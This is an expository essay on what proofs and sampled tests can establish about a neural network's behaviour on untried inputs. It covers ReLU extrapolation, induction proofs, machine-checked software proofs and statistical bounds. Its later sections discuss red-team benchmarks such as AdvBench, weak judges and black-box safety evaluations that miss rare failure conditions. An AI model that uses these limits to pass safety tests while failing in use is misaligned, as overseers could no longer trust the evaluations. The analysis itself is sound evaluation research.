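# What Testing and Proof Can Establish About a Neural Network's Behaviour on Unseen Inputs

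## What a guarantee about an untried input is

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable constants, which a computer has tuned until the outputs fit a collection of examples. Engineers usually judge the network by testing it on inputs whose correct outputs they know and counting the mistakes. But nearly every input that a working network receives is absent from both the examples and the tests. Part of what we can know about its behaviour on those inputs comes from statistics and learning theory. Another part comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs.

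### How a network computes a function

A function is a rule that assigns exactly one output to each input. Squaring, for example, assigns 9 to both 3 and −3. It has infinitely many inputs, but its rule fits on one line, so a proof can cover every input at once. We can prove that no square is negative without trying every number.

A network consists of small units arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Each unit multiplies its inputs by constants called weights, adds up the results and another constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. Since a ReLU unit either outputs zero or passes its sum along unchanged, the graph of the whole network's function consists of flat pieces. On each piece the output is affine, meaning that it is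 a weighted sum of the network's inputs plus a constant. The pieces meet at kinks where some unit switches on or off.

*Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes by Bollig (2026), describes two small networks, each with two inputs and three ReLU units. The first computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂). The last two terms always add up to x₂, and the first term adds the difference when x₁ is larger, so the network returns the larger input for every pair of numbers. The second network has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, which are harder to interpret at a glance. It comes close to the larger input in three tests, returning 3.049 for (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93), but it does not compute the larger input for any pair of negative numbers. The signs of four constants are enough to prove this. The output is 0.07 plus positive multiples of three ReLU units, and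 a ReLU unit is never negative, so the output is at least 0.07 for every pair of numbers. For (−5, −5), the network returns 0.07 instead of −5.

Training is the process that sets the weights. A programmer supplies examples, each an input with its desired output, and a loss, a number that measures how far an output is from the desired one (often the squared difference). An algorithm then adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over the examples. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, keep this average apart from a second quantity, the expected loss over the source that produced the examples. With n examples (Xᵢ, Yᵢ), a network N and a loss ℓ, training lowers

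(1/n) · [ℓ(N(X₁), Y₁) + … + ℓ(N(Xₙ), Yₙ)],

while the quantity of interest is the expectation of ℓ(N(X), Y) for a fresh pair (X, Y). The source, treated as a probability distribution, is the training distribution.

Even an average loss of zero on the training examples does not determine what a model does on an untried input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates this with addition modulo 5, which adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by five. Suppose the training examples are 1 + 2 → 3, 1 + 4 → 0 and 3 + 4 → 2. A lookup table that stores these three examples has zero loss, and so does a program that carries out the addition. Given 2 + 4, the program returns 1, but the table has no entry for it.

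An untried input may still be an ordinary draw from the training distribution. Inputs are "out of distribution" when they come from a different source than the training examples did. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines the term as a difference between the distributions of the training and test data. This includes a new source that produces familiar inputs in different proportions, as well as one that produces inputs the old source never could. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the term does not specify what has changed. For a network trained on numbers drawn from between 0 and 3, the number 10 is out of distribution, while 1.5 is not, even if it is untried.

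### A worked example: squaring with three units

Consider the network

N(x) = ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(x − 1) + 2 ReLU(x − 2).

N returns 0, 1, 4 and 9 at the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3, so its loss would be zero if those four points were the training set. The four matches would show that N was the squaring function if N were known to be a polynomial of low degree, but it is not a polynomial. We can find its values at other inputs by checking which units are on.

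| Inputs | Units that are on | N(x) | N(x) − x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | first | x | x(1 − x) |
| 1 to 2 | first and second | x + 2(x − 1) = 3x − 2 | (x − 1)(2 − x) |
| 2 to 3 | all three | 3x − 2 + 2(x − 2) = 5x − 6 | (x − 2)(3 − x) |

In every row the error is a product of two numbers that are at least zero and add up to 1. If one of them is ½ + t, the other is ½ − t, and their product is ¼ − t², which is at most ¼. So N never falls below x² on the interval from 0 to 3, and never exceeds it by more than ¼. We know this holds at inputs such as √2 and 2.718 without having to try them. The error reaches ¼ at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5.

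The figure of ¼ comes from a general formula. A straight chord of width h differs from a curve with second derivative f″ by at most f″h²/8. For x², the second derivative is 2, so the bound is ¼ when h = 1. *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* (2016) cuts the interval from 0 to 1 into 2ᵐ equal pieces and obtains an error of 2^(−2m−2), so halving the width divides the error by four. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to measure how far trained ReLU networks fall short.

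Now for the inputs beyond 3. The formula in the table's last row, 5x − 6, never relied on x being less than 3. It needs all three units to be on, and they are on for every x above 2. There is no fourth unit to bend the line again. Hence N(x) = 5x − 6 for every x from 2 up, and N(10) is 44, where squaring gives 100. The shortfall beyond 3 is (x − 2)(x − 3), which is 56 at x = 10 and 9,506 at x = 100. (Below zero all the units are off and N returns 0, so N(−3) is 0 instead of 9.)

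Adding units doesn't fix this. If a network joins points on the parabola spaced h apart, the last at x = 3, its final piece has slope 6 − h and continues past 3, so the network's value at 10 is 51 − 7h. As added units shrink h from 1 towards 0, the error between 0 and 3 vanishes, and the value at 10 rises from 44 towards 51. Rocha and colleagues arrive at the same limit for a ReLU network trained on x² between −3 and 3. Past 3, the network roughly follows 6x − 9, which is 51 at x = 10.

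N's weights were picked by hand, but similar behaviour can arise in a trained network. Pastore and Carnini (2020), in *Extrapolating from neural network models*, trained a network of eight ReLU units on points of the parabola between 0 and 1, holding back a fifth of the 100 points they generated. The mean squared error was about 0.00005 on the training points and very similar on the held-back ones. Between 1 and 2, the output followed a straight line instead of the parabola. The network did far better beyond 1 when they also gave it x² as an input, but this meant that a person had supplied the missing rule.

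Hanin (2021), in *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D*, has a theorem that bears on N directly. It concerns networks with one layer of ReLU units plus a free linear term, and among those that fit a given set of points exactly, it describes all the ones whose unit weights have the smallest sum of squares. For the points (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9), every such network equals 5x − 6 beyond 2, just as N does. To the left of 1 every one of them equals x, so at −3 they return −3, a different wrong answer from N's. Between 1 and 2 the theorem leaves some room, and at 1.5 the value can be anything from 1.5 to 2.5 with all four points still fitted perfectly. Hanin does not show that gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, ends up at one of these networks, and calls it plausible but not obvious. (A more general theorem on straight-line extrapolation, in *How Neural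 Networks Extrapolate* (2020), does concern networks trained that way.)

The proof now covers N's behaviour on every real number, and it shows that N is a bad model of squaring. But suppose a water company charges 1 per unit for the first unit, 3 per unit for the second and 5 per unit for everything after that. Then N(x) is exactly the bill for x units, and 44 is the right charge for ten. The function and the proof haven't changed, so the proof alone can't establish that N does what somebody wanted. A trained network can also happen to be right outside the range it was trained on. Rocha and colleagues report that a ReLU network trained on the absolute value |x|, over an interval that includes the kink at zero, continues it with essentially no error, because |x| is itself made of flat pieces.

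### Three kinds of claim

A property is a statement about a network's inputs and outputs that is either true or false, and the input region is the set of inputs the claim covers. A specification is the property that a system is required to have, written so that a computer can check it. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) writes a specification as a pair consisting of a condition on the input and a condition on the output. The verification question is then whether every input that meets the first condition leads to an output that meets the second. For example, a specification for N could require N(x) to be within ¼ of x² whenever x is between 0 and 3. N meets this specification, but would not if the upper limit were 10 instead of 3, because x = 10 is a counterexample.

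The strongest claim is that a property holds for every input in a region, and a proof of it is a universal guarantee. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) contrasts a proof, which covers the whole region, with a test, which checks one specific input. The bound of ¼ for N is a universal guarantee. It needs no assumption about how often each input occurs, so the error is at most ¼ for any source of inputs that stays between 0 and 3.

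A weaker claim allows exceptions and limits their frequency. If x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 3, the error of N exceeds 0.24 with probability exactly 1/5, since that happens only within 0.1 of the three worst points. This claim depends on the source of the inputs as well as on N. For N the probability follows from the formula, but for most networks people have to infer it from a sample. The result is then a statistical guarantee, which is a bound on how often the property fails, valid with a stated confidence for inputs from a stated source. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, deliberately tolerate exceptions. They require a classifier to withstand most small disturbances of its input instead of all of them, because training against the worst case can be too conservative and reduce ordinary performance.

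The claim may instead be about an average. For the same source, the average error of N is the area between N and the parabola divided by 3, which is exactly 1/6. We can calculate this with an integral, without running N on any samples. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start from this comparison between integration and sampling in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, where they look for ways to compute a network's average output from its weights. But an average doesn't show how the errors are spread. A function that was exact on 599 inputs out of 600 and off by 100 on the remaining one would also have an average error of 1/6.

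Claims about frequencies and averages can fail when the source of inputs changes. Suppose x is now equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. The average error of N rises from 1/6 to about 13.9, and the error exceeds ¼ on about 68% of inputs. Zhao writes the expected loss under the new source as the old expected loss plus a term for the change of distribution. Accuracy under the old source, however high, does not by itself bound that term. The universal guarantee on the interval from 0 to 3 remains true, but it covers only three-tenths of inputs from the new source.

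### Three separate unknowns

Whether a network will behave well on an untried input depends on what the network computes, what it should compute and which inputs will arrive. People can know any two of these without knowing the third.

For N the first is fully settled. A larger network's weights are just as open to inspection, and they specify its function completely, but the function has too many pieces for anyone to read. Three units allow at most eight combinations of on and off, while a hundred units allow up to 2¹⁰⁰.

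The correct output is easy to specify for a network that squares numbers or calculates water bills. Bollig gives the harder example of a classifier for animal pictures, which is presumably correct when it labels dogs as dogs and cats as cats. Proving that would require a mathematical definition of which arrays of pixels depict a dog, and anyone who had one would hardly need the network. Other requirements can be stated formally, such as that small changes to an image leave its label unchanged, or that a loan decision stay the same when only the applicant's gender changes. These requirements are useful, but a classifier can meet the first without being accurate, for example by labelling every picture "cat".

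The third unknown lies outside the network. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that safety guarantees for AI systems rest on three components, which roughly match the three unknowns. A verifier produces the proof or the bound, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a world model describes the system's surroundings, including how they respond to the system as well as which inputs are likely. Any guarantee holds relative to the world model. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in, which suggests a failure rate below one per million miles in the same conditions. If other motorists get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them, that figure may no longer apply, even though the car's software is unchanged.

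## How finite evidence settles a mathematical function

Multiply two whole numbers that differ by 2, and the result is one less than the square of the number between them: 3 × 5 is 15, and 99 × 101 is 9,999. One line of algebra shows that this always happens:

(x − 1)(x + 1) = x² + x − x − 1 = x² − 1.

The line uses only the rules for multiplying out brackets and cancelling, not any particular value of x. Those rules hold for all numbers, so the conclusion does too. The proof needs both the formula on the left, which gives us the function's structure, and the formula on the right, which is an exact specification to compare it with.

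### One argument for every length

Many programs accept inputs of any length, and proofs about them usually use induction. We prove the claim for the shortest input, then prove that if it holds after k steps, it also holds after k + 1.

Take schoolbook addition. The program works through the columns from right to left, starting with column 0 and a carry of 0. In column k it adds the two digits aₖ and bₖ and the incoming carry cₖ to get a total t, which is at most 9 + 9 + 1 = 19. It writes down the last digit of t and passes on a carry of 1 if t is at least 10, and 0 otherwise. The claim is that after k columns

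(number written so far) + cₖ · 10ᵏ = (last k digits of the first number) + (last k digits of the second).

Before the first column, both sides are 0. Column k increases the right side by (aₖ + bₖ) · 10ᵏ. On the left, the program uses up the old carry, worth cₖ · 10ᵏ, and adds a new digit and a new carry, together worth t · 10ᵏ, so the left side increases by the same amount, (t − cₖ) · 10ᵏ. After the last column, the program writes the final carry in front, and the claim is then that the sum is correct.

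There are only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 combinations of two digits and a carry, so we can test the rule for one column exhaustively. If all 200 tests pass, the induction extends the result to every pair of numbers. Testing the whole program on all pairs of numbers with up to ten digits would take 10²⁰ runs and would still leave longer numbers untested. The 200 tests are enough only because we know that the program treats every column alike and that nothing except the carry passes between columns.

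Sorting works the same way, though its specification takes more care. The output must be in ascending order, and it must contain exactly the items of the input, each the same number of times. Without the second condition, a program that always returned an empty list would be correct. Insertion sort takes the items one at a time and puts each in front of the first larger item already in its list, or at the end if there is none. An empty list is in order. If the list is in order after k items, everything ahead of the new item is no larger than it and everything behind is larger, so the list is still in order after k + 1. The second condition also holds, because no step drops or copies an item.

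### When testing is itself a proof

Sometimes we know what kind of function we have but not its formula. A polynomial of degree at most d is a weighted sum of 1, x, x² and so on up to xᵈ. Its values at any d + 1 different points determine it. Suppose two such polynomials agreed at d + 1 points. Their difference would have degree at most d and be zero at all those points, but such a polynomial has at most d zeros unless it is zero everywhere, so the two polynomials are the same.

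If a polynomial of degree at most three returns 0, 1, 4 and 9 at the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3, it is therefore x², and those four tests are a complete proof. They prove much less if the degree could be four. For any constant c, the polynomial

x² + c · x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

passes all four tests, and with c = 1 its value at 4 is 40 instead of 16. The ReLU network N passes them as well and returns 44 at 10.

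For ReLU networks, further tests never close the gap. The combination

ReLU(x − a) − 2 ReLU(x − a − w) + ReLU(x − a − 2w)

is a spike that starts at a, ends at a + 2w and is zero everywhere else. We can make it as narrow as we like and multiply it up to any height, so it fits between any two test points. A network of just three units can return zero at a million test points and a million at some point between them. A limit on the degree of a polynomial rules out such spikes, while a limit on the number of units doesn't (unless it is below three).

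Finitely many tests can also prove that a sorting network works on every input. A sorting network (unrelated to neural networks) is a fixed list of instructions, each of which compares two positions and swaps their contents if they are in the wrong order. By the zero-one principle, a sorting network for n items that sorts all 2ⁿ sequences of zeros and ones will sort any n numbers, so 1,024 tests are enough for ten items. To see why, suppose the network fails on some input, leaving a number u ahead of a smaller one. If we replace every number in that input that is at least u with 1, and every other number with 0, each comparison either does what it did before or meets a tie, where a swap makes no difference. The output then has a 1 ahead of a 0, so the network also fails on a sequence of zeros and ones.

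Polynomials in several variables can require too many tests to be practical. If each of 20 variables appears with powers up to 4, a full grid has 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, test points. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma shows that a few random tests are nearly as good. Let P be a polynomial that is not zero everywhere, with total degree d (the largest sum of exponents in any one term). If we choose the value of each variable independently and uniformly from a finite set S with |S| members, P equals zero at the chosen point with probability at most d/|S|.

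The proof is again by induction, now on the number of variables. With one variable, P has at most d zeros, so at most d of the |S| choices are zeros. With more variables, let x be one that appears in P and let k be its highest power. The coefficient of xᵏ is a polynomial in the other variables, with degree at most d − k. By the induction assumption, it is zero with probability at most (d − k)/|S|. If the coefficient is nonzero, fixing the other variables leaves a polynomial of degree k in x alone, which is zero with probability at most k/|S|. The two bounds add up to d/|S|.

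Suppose we want to check the identity

(p² + q²)(r² + s²) = (pr − qs)² + (ps + qr)²

without multiplying it out. The difference of the two sides has total degree at most 4. If we draw each value from the whole numbers up to a million, a false identity of this degree survives one test with probability at most 4 in a million, and five independent tests with probability at most about 10⁻²⁷. The randomness here comes from the tester's own draw of test points and has nothing to do with which inputs people will use later. What the tests support is a claim about every input, with a tiny chance that a false identity has slipped through. For a ReLU network there is no such bound, because a spike can occupy as small a share of the inputs as we like.

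### Patterns that held and then failed

When nothing is known about the structure, a long run of successes can be very misleading, even in pure mathematics.

A famous example comes from integrals that David and Jonathan Borwein studied in a 2001 paper. The area under sin(x)/x from zero to infinity is π/2. Multiplying the function by sin(x/3)/(x/3) leaves the area at exactly π/2, as does including further factors with 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13 in place of 3. Adding the factor with 15 reduces the area by about 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹.

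The cause is that adding 1/15 to 1/3 + 1/5 + … + 1/13 raises the sum from about 0.955 to about 1.022, past the threshold of 1. The integral is proportional to the height at the centre of a plateau that starts out flat and extends a distance of 1 to either side. Each factor replaces the height at every point with the average height over a window around it, which reaches 1/3 to either side for the first factor, 1/5 for the next, and so on. This wears the plateau down from its edges inwards, but the height at the centre stays the same until the reaches of the windows add up to more than 1.

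If we multiply each integrand by 2 cos(x), the threshold becomes 2. The pattern then holds for the first 56 integrals, up to the one that adds the factor with 111, and fails at 113 by about 2.3 × 10⁻¹³⁸. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so it would never show the difference.

A pattern in the prime numbers lasts far longer. The logarithmic integral li(x), the integral of 1/ln t from 0 to x, is a good estimate of the number of primes up to x. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and li gives about 78,628. At 10²⁴ the estimate is too high by about 17 billion, and it has been too high everywhere anyone has calculated both numbers. Yet J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that the count of primes eventually exceeds li(x), and that which of the two is larger changes infinitely often. Mathematicians have since shown that the count first exceeds li(x) somewhere between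 10¹⁹ and about 1.4 × 10³¹⁶. Someone who tested whole numbers in order would therefore see more than ten quintillion successes before the first failure.

Other patterns turn out to be true. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that is important for the distribution of primes. By 2021 Platt and Trudgian had confirmed it for more than twelve trillion zeros, which left infinitely many unchecked. Anthropic's AI model Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), the proof has 17.4 million lines, and six separate checking programs accept it.

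### Machine-checked proofs about software

The Riemann proof is written in Lean, a language that, like Rocq, lets people or AI models write a statement and its proof so that a computer can check every step. Lean is a large program, but its creator, Leo de Moura, explains in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026) that anyone relying on a result needs to trust only the kernel, the part that checks proofs.

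The same tools work for software, because a program is also an exact object and every instruction has a defined effect. For a long time, most people avoided them because the proofs took so much work. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that AI would reduce this work. Language models make things up, but that matters little when they write proofs, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

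Ten months later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described a project with the company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the libraries come from Google's OSS-Fuzz project. OSS-Fuzz is a service for fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of machine-made inputs to find any that crash it. Anthropic turned what each existing fuzz test looks for into a property of the compiled program.

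EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that, from each of 239 entry points and for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code). The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of fuzzing could cover them all. A proof can cover every input by the same kind of induction used for addition. For instance, to show that a loop never reads past the end of its data, one finds a statement about the current position that is true at the start and stays true after each round.

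The work took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 180 million lines of Rocq in total, and about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or roughly 33 lines of proof per instruction. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) gives a total of a billion lines, but 239 programs at 600,000 lines each would come to about 143 million, which is much closer to the lower figure. The seL4 proof took 20 person-years, but the comparison is inexact because that proof covers what the system does as well as the absence of crashes. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in the library libexpat.

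These guarantees hold for a model of a machine in which each program runs as a single thread on a RISC-V processor, has all its libraries built in, uses a fixed amount of memory and interacts with a simplified version of Linux. According to OpenNET, this leaves out problems with multiple threads, separately loaded libraries and faulty hardware. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes Anthropic's remark that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM". Leip's team has a proof for a program on the more complicated x86 processors, under conditions that include a particular processor and a system where requests for memory never fail. The theorem also does not rule out a crash during start-up, before the main part of the program begins.

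Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, report that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code agents wrote over three million lines of Lean proof for the messaging app Signal. The proofs verify Signal's core cryptographic protections down to the machine instructions, so they don't depend on the compiler translating the source code correctly. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) puts the count at about 6.5 million lines and says the verified program is a small one built around Signal's code for one-to-one sessions and messages, not Signal's whole library.

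### Proving the right statement

A program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. An image decoder that returned every picture upside down could satisfy the property that Claude proved for the 123 libraries. Some software already has a stronger specification. According to OpenNET, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code conforms to the published standard for that compression format. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes the same approach for cryptography, with proofs that cover all inputs meeting stated preconditions.

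de Moura gives an example short enough to read in full. An AI model translated zlib into Lean and proved that for any data under one gibibyte, and at any compression level, decompressing the compressed data returns the original. That is exact, and it is what users care about most. But the theorem doesn't require the compressed data to be any smaller, so a pair of programs that both returned their input unchanged would satisfy it too.

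A proof checker can't detect when a statement differs from what its author meant. Novaknown reports that OpenAI published machine-checked files with a large batch of AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026, and that about 38 of the 290 files did not state the theorem in their paper. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes writing the specification and modelling the system. Parts of the system outside the model can also fail. A programmer who blogs as kirancodes fuzzed a verified version of zlib and found a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the software that the verified code runs on.

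Sometimes testing has to support the specification itself. In the same project, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the programming language Python and proved that it follows a formal account of how Python behaves. Nobody has fully formalised the real Python, so Anthropic tested whether it behaves that way by running more than 1.7 million random programs through both the interpreter and the real Python. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the differences were known edge cases.

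### Why cheap proofs don't carry over to weights

Programmers write code in parts, each with a job, and a proof can follow the same division. A trained network doesn't come divided into parts with known jobs, though in some ways it is a simpler program than a compression library. It only multiplies, adds and applies a fixed function such as ReLU, and it always finishes.

Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, illustrate the division with cryptographic code. One set of tools translates the code from Rust into Lean, and libraries of formal specifications supply the mathematical targets. This produces a series of proof obligations, separate statements that must all hold for the code to be correct. Two AI provers, Aristotle and Aleph, try to prove them. The code's functions have intended meanings, so people can specify what each one should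 do before proving that it does it.

The proof for schoolbook addition depended on the carry in the same way. A programmer put the carry there, and the induction claim states its value. Suppose a network trained on sums adds correctly, though nobody built a carry into its weights. Some combination of its units may act as a carry, or the network may use another method, or different methods for different numbers. Until someone finds a statement that can replace the claim about the carry, a proof has to go through the vast number of combinations of on and off units.

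I think code doesn't have to be readable for someone to prove things about it. Claude's proofs were about compiled code, which is nearly as unreadable as a list of weights. The proof doesn't have to make sense to people either. The title of Novaknown's article notes that no human has read the Riemann proof. But I think a compiler preserves what matters for the proof. The loops and memory limits are still in the machine instructions, and any reason the programmer had for why a loop stays within its data still applies. Training, by contrast, only lowers the average loss on examples, so a network can end up right on almost every input without there being any short reason why it is right on all of them.

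Bugs are also easier to fix in code than in a network. When a property turned out to be false for a library, Claude could change the faulty lines and prove the property for the repaired version. A network has no faulty lines to change, and although more training might remove the violation, it changes many weights at once and may cause another elsewhere.

AI provers may help by searching for a proof's missing intermediate statements, and researchers have extracted whole programs from a few small networks. For a large trained network, nobody knows whether the properties people care about have proofs of manageable length, even if they are true.

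## What testing on samples can establish

People can test a network without knowing anything about its structure by drawing inputs from some source, running the network on them and counting the failures. This can yield a statistical guarantee but never a universal one, because the network's output could always spike between the test points.

### No failures in n tests

Suppose a network fails on a share p of the inputs that a source produces. One random test passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). That falls to 5% when pn equals the natural logarithm of 20, or 2.996. So if p were 3/n or more, a clean run of n tests would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. Statisticians call 3/n the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for p. (This isn't a 95% probability that p is below 3/n, which would also depend on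 what we believed before the test.)

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have performed a procedure on more than 30 patients without a disastrous complication. At n = 30, the exact limit is 9.5%, and the rule gives 10%. One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

The rule also applies to the earlier example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in. If we treat each mile as a test, the limit is three failures per million miles. A car that averages one failure per million miles would cover that distance without a failure 37% of the time.

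*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the bound to AdvBench, a benchmark of 520 prompts that ask a language model for something harmful. If the model gives no harmful answers, the bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%. The middle column below gives the chance that a model passes all 520 tests at each true failure rate, and the last column gives the number of consecutive passes needed to lower the bound to that rate.

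| True failure rate | Chance of passing 520 tests | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 300,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 99.99995% | 3 billion |

Kaur also asks how strongly a run of tests without failures should favour one failure rate over another twice as high. For rates of 1 in 200 and 1 in 100, 458 clean tests multiply the odds in favour of the lower rate by ten. For rates of 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 1,000, all 520 tests multiply them by only about 1.3. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are large enough for common kinds of harm but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

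At one test per second, three billion tests would take 95 years. Butler and Finelli at NASA described the same problem for ordinary software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They found that measuring a life-critical program's reliability with classical statistics takes an exorbitant amount of testing, and that models which extrapolate from the program's improvement over time don't avoid the need for it. Running a thousand copies of a neural network at once would cut the 95 years to five weeks, but someone would still have to supply three billion inputs from the right source and judge the outputs.

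### What the bound assumes

The bound requires that the tests come from the same source as the inputs the claim is about, that they are independent of each other, and that the judge recognises failures. It doesn't depend on how the network produces its outputs, so it would hold equally well for a person or any other system.

The first assumption, that the tests are a random draw from the inputs the network will meet, can fail even when the source of those inputs stays the same. It fails if a developer trains the network on the test questions. The network could then pass every test by storing the answers, as a lookup table would.

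Tests that resemble each other are not independent. Suppose 1,000 tests consist of 100 questions, each in ten wordings. If the ten wordings always pass or fail together, there are only 100 independent tests, and the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate after no failures is 3% instead of 0.3%. Selective reporting also makes results misleading. If twenty networks each fail at a rate of 3/n, the chance that at least one passes all n tests is 64%. A company that publishes only that network's result is reporting a success that was due to chance.

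When a judge catches only half of all failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after n tests with no detected failures doubles from 3/n to 6/n. If the judge always misses some kind of failure, no number of tests with that judge will reveal it. For many tasks, people can also disagree about what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) describes tests where a language model answers the same prompt many times and a judge labels each answer. The measured failure rate is particularly sensitive to where the judge draws the line between a safe answer and one that should have been a refusal. The researchers checked 100 randomly chosen labels by hand. Even if all 100 were right, the 3/n rule would only limit the judge's error rate to 3%, far above the failure rates that matter for rare harms.

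### A condition that the tests miss

Suppose a network works well except under one condition, where it always fails, and that this condition holds for 1 input in 100,000. The probability that a test on 10,000 inputs includes no such input is 0.99999^10,000, or about 90%, so the test would probably not reveal the problem. Over ten million uses, the network would fail about 100 times because of it.

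The 3/n bound is still correct here. Ten thousand tests without a failure put an upper limit of 3 in 10,000 on the failure rate, so they don't show that the network never fails. At that limit, it would fail about 3,000 times in ten million uses. The testers would need about 300,000 inputs to have a 95% chance of meeting the condition at least once.

Srivastava (2026) proves in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* that no way of analysing the results can make up for tests that miss the condition. In a black-box evaluation, the evaluator sees only a network's outputs, not its weights. Suppose a second network behaves identically to the one above, except that it never fails. In ten million uses, we expect 100 failures from the first network and none from the second. Unless a test meets the condition, the evaluator sees the same outputs from both and has to give the same estimate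 for both. Because the expected counts are 100 apart, any estimate is off by at least 50 for one of the networks. The tests miss the condition 90% of the time, so the average error is at least 45 failures for one of the two.

In general, let the condition hold for a share ε of the test inputs and a share δ of the inputs in use, and let L be the difference it makes to the average loss. The same argument shows that after m tests, any estimate of the average loss in use has an average error of at least

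(δL/2) · (1 − ε)ᵐ

for one of the two networks. (Srivastava's theorem has a 4 in place of the 2, because one step of the proof is looser.) When δ is as small as ε, this is a tiny error in the failure rate, and it only adds up over millions of uses. The error becomes large when the condition is much more common in use than in the tests. Srivastava's example is a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow and whose owner drives only in a snowy region, which is a change of source.

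Choosing each test input based on the earlier answers doesn't help in the worst case. To prove this, Srivastava uses a random function to scatter the condition over the inputs, so that every new input meets it with probability ε no matter how the evaluator picked it. The chance that at least one of m tests meets the condition is then at most mε, which is 10% in the example. But real conditions aren't usually scattered like this. A tester who thinks snow might matter can test the car in it. Srivastava leaves open how much choosing tests this way helps when failures follow a pattern.

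### Forecasting from near misses

Counting failures doesn't show that some passes were much closer to failure than others. Testers can measure this difference in language models, which compute a probability for each possible next word and usually pick one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get a refusal one time and a harmful answer another. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the probability that a query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. Even a query that has never produced a harmful answer has an elicitation probability, and the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test can indicate how high they will get among many more queries.

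The forecast extrapolates a pattern among the riskiest queries. Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, and the method assumes that it will halve again with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The forecast probability is then 10⁻² for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the riskiest in 100,000.

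Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). They assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as that score rises. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random values, partly justifies this assumption. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest value approaches one of three families as the number of values grows. One of them, the Gumbel family, has the straight-line tail. Jones and colleagues chose it by analogy with how language models improve during training, and did not test how well the other two families fit.

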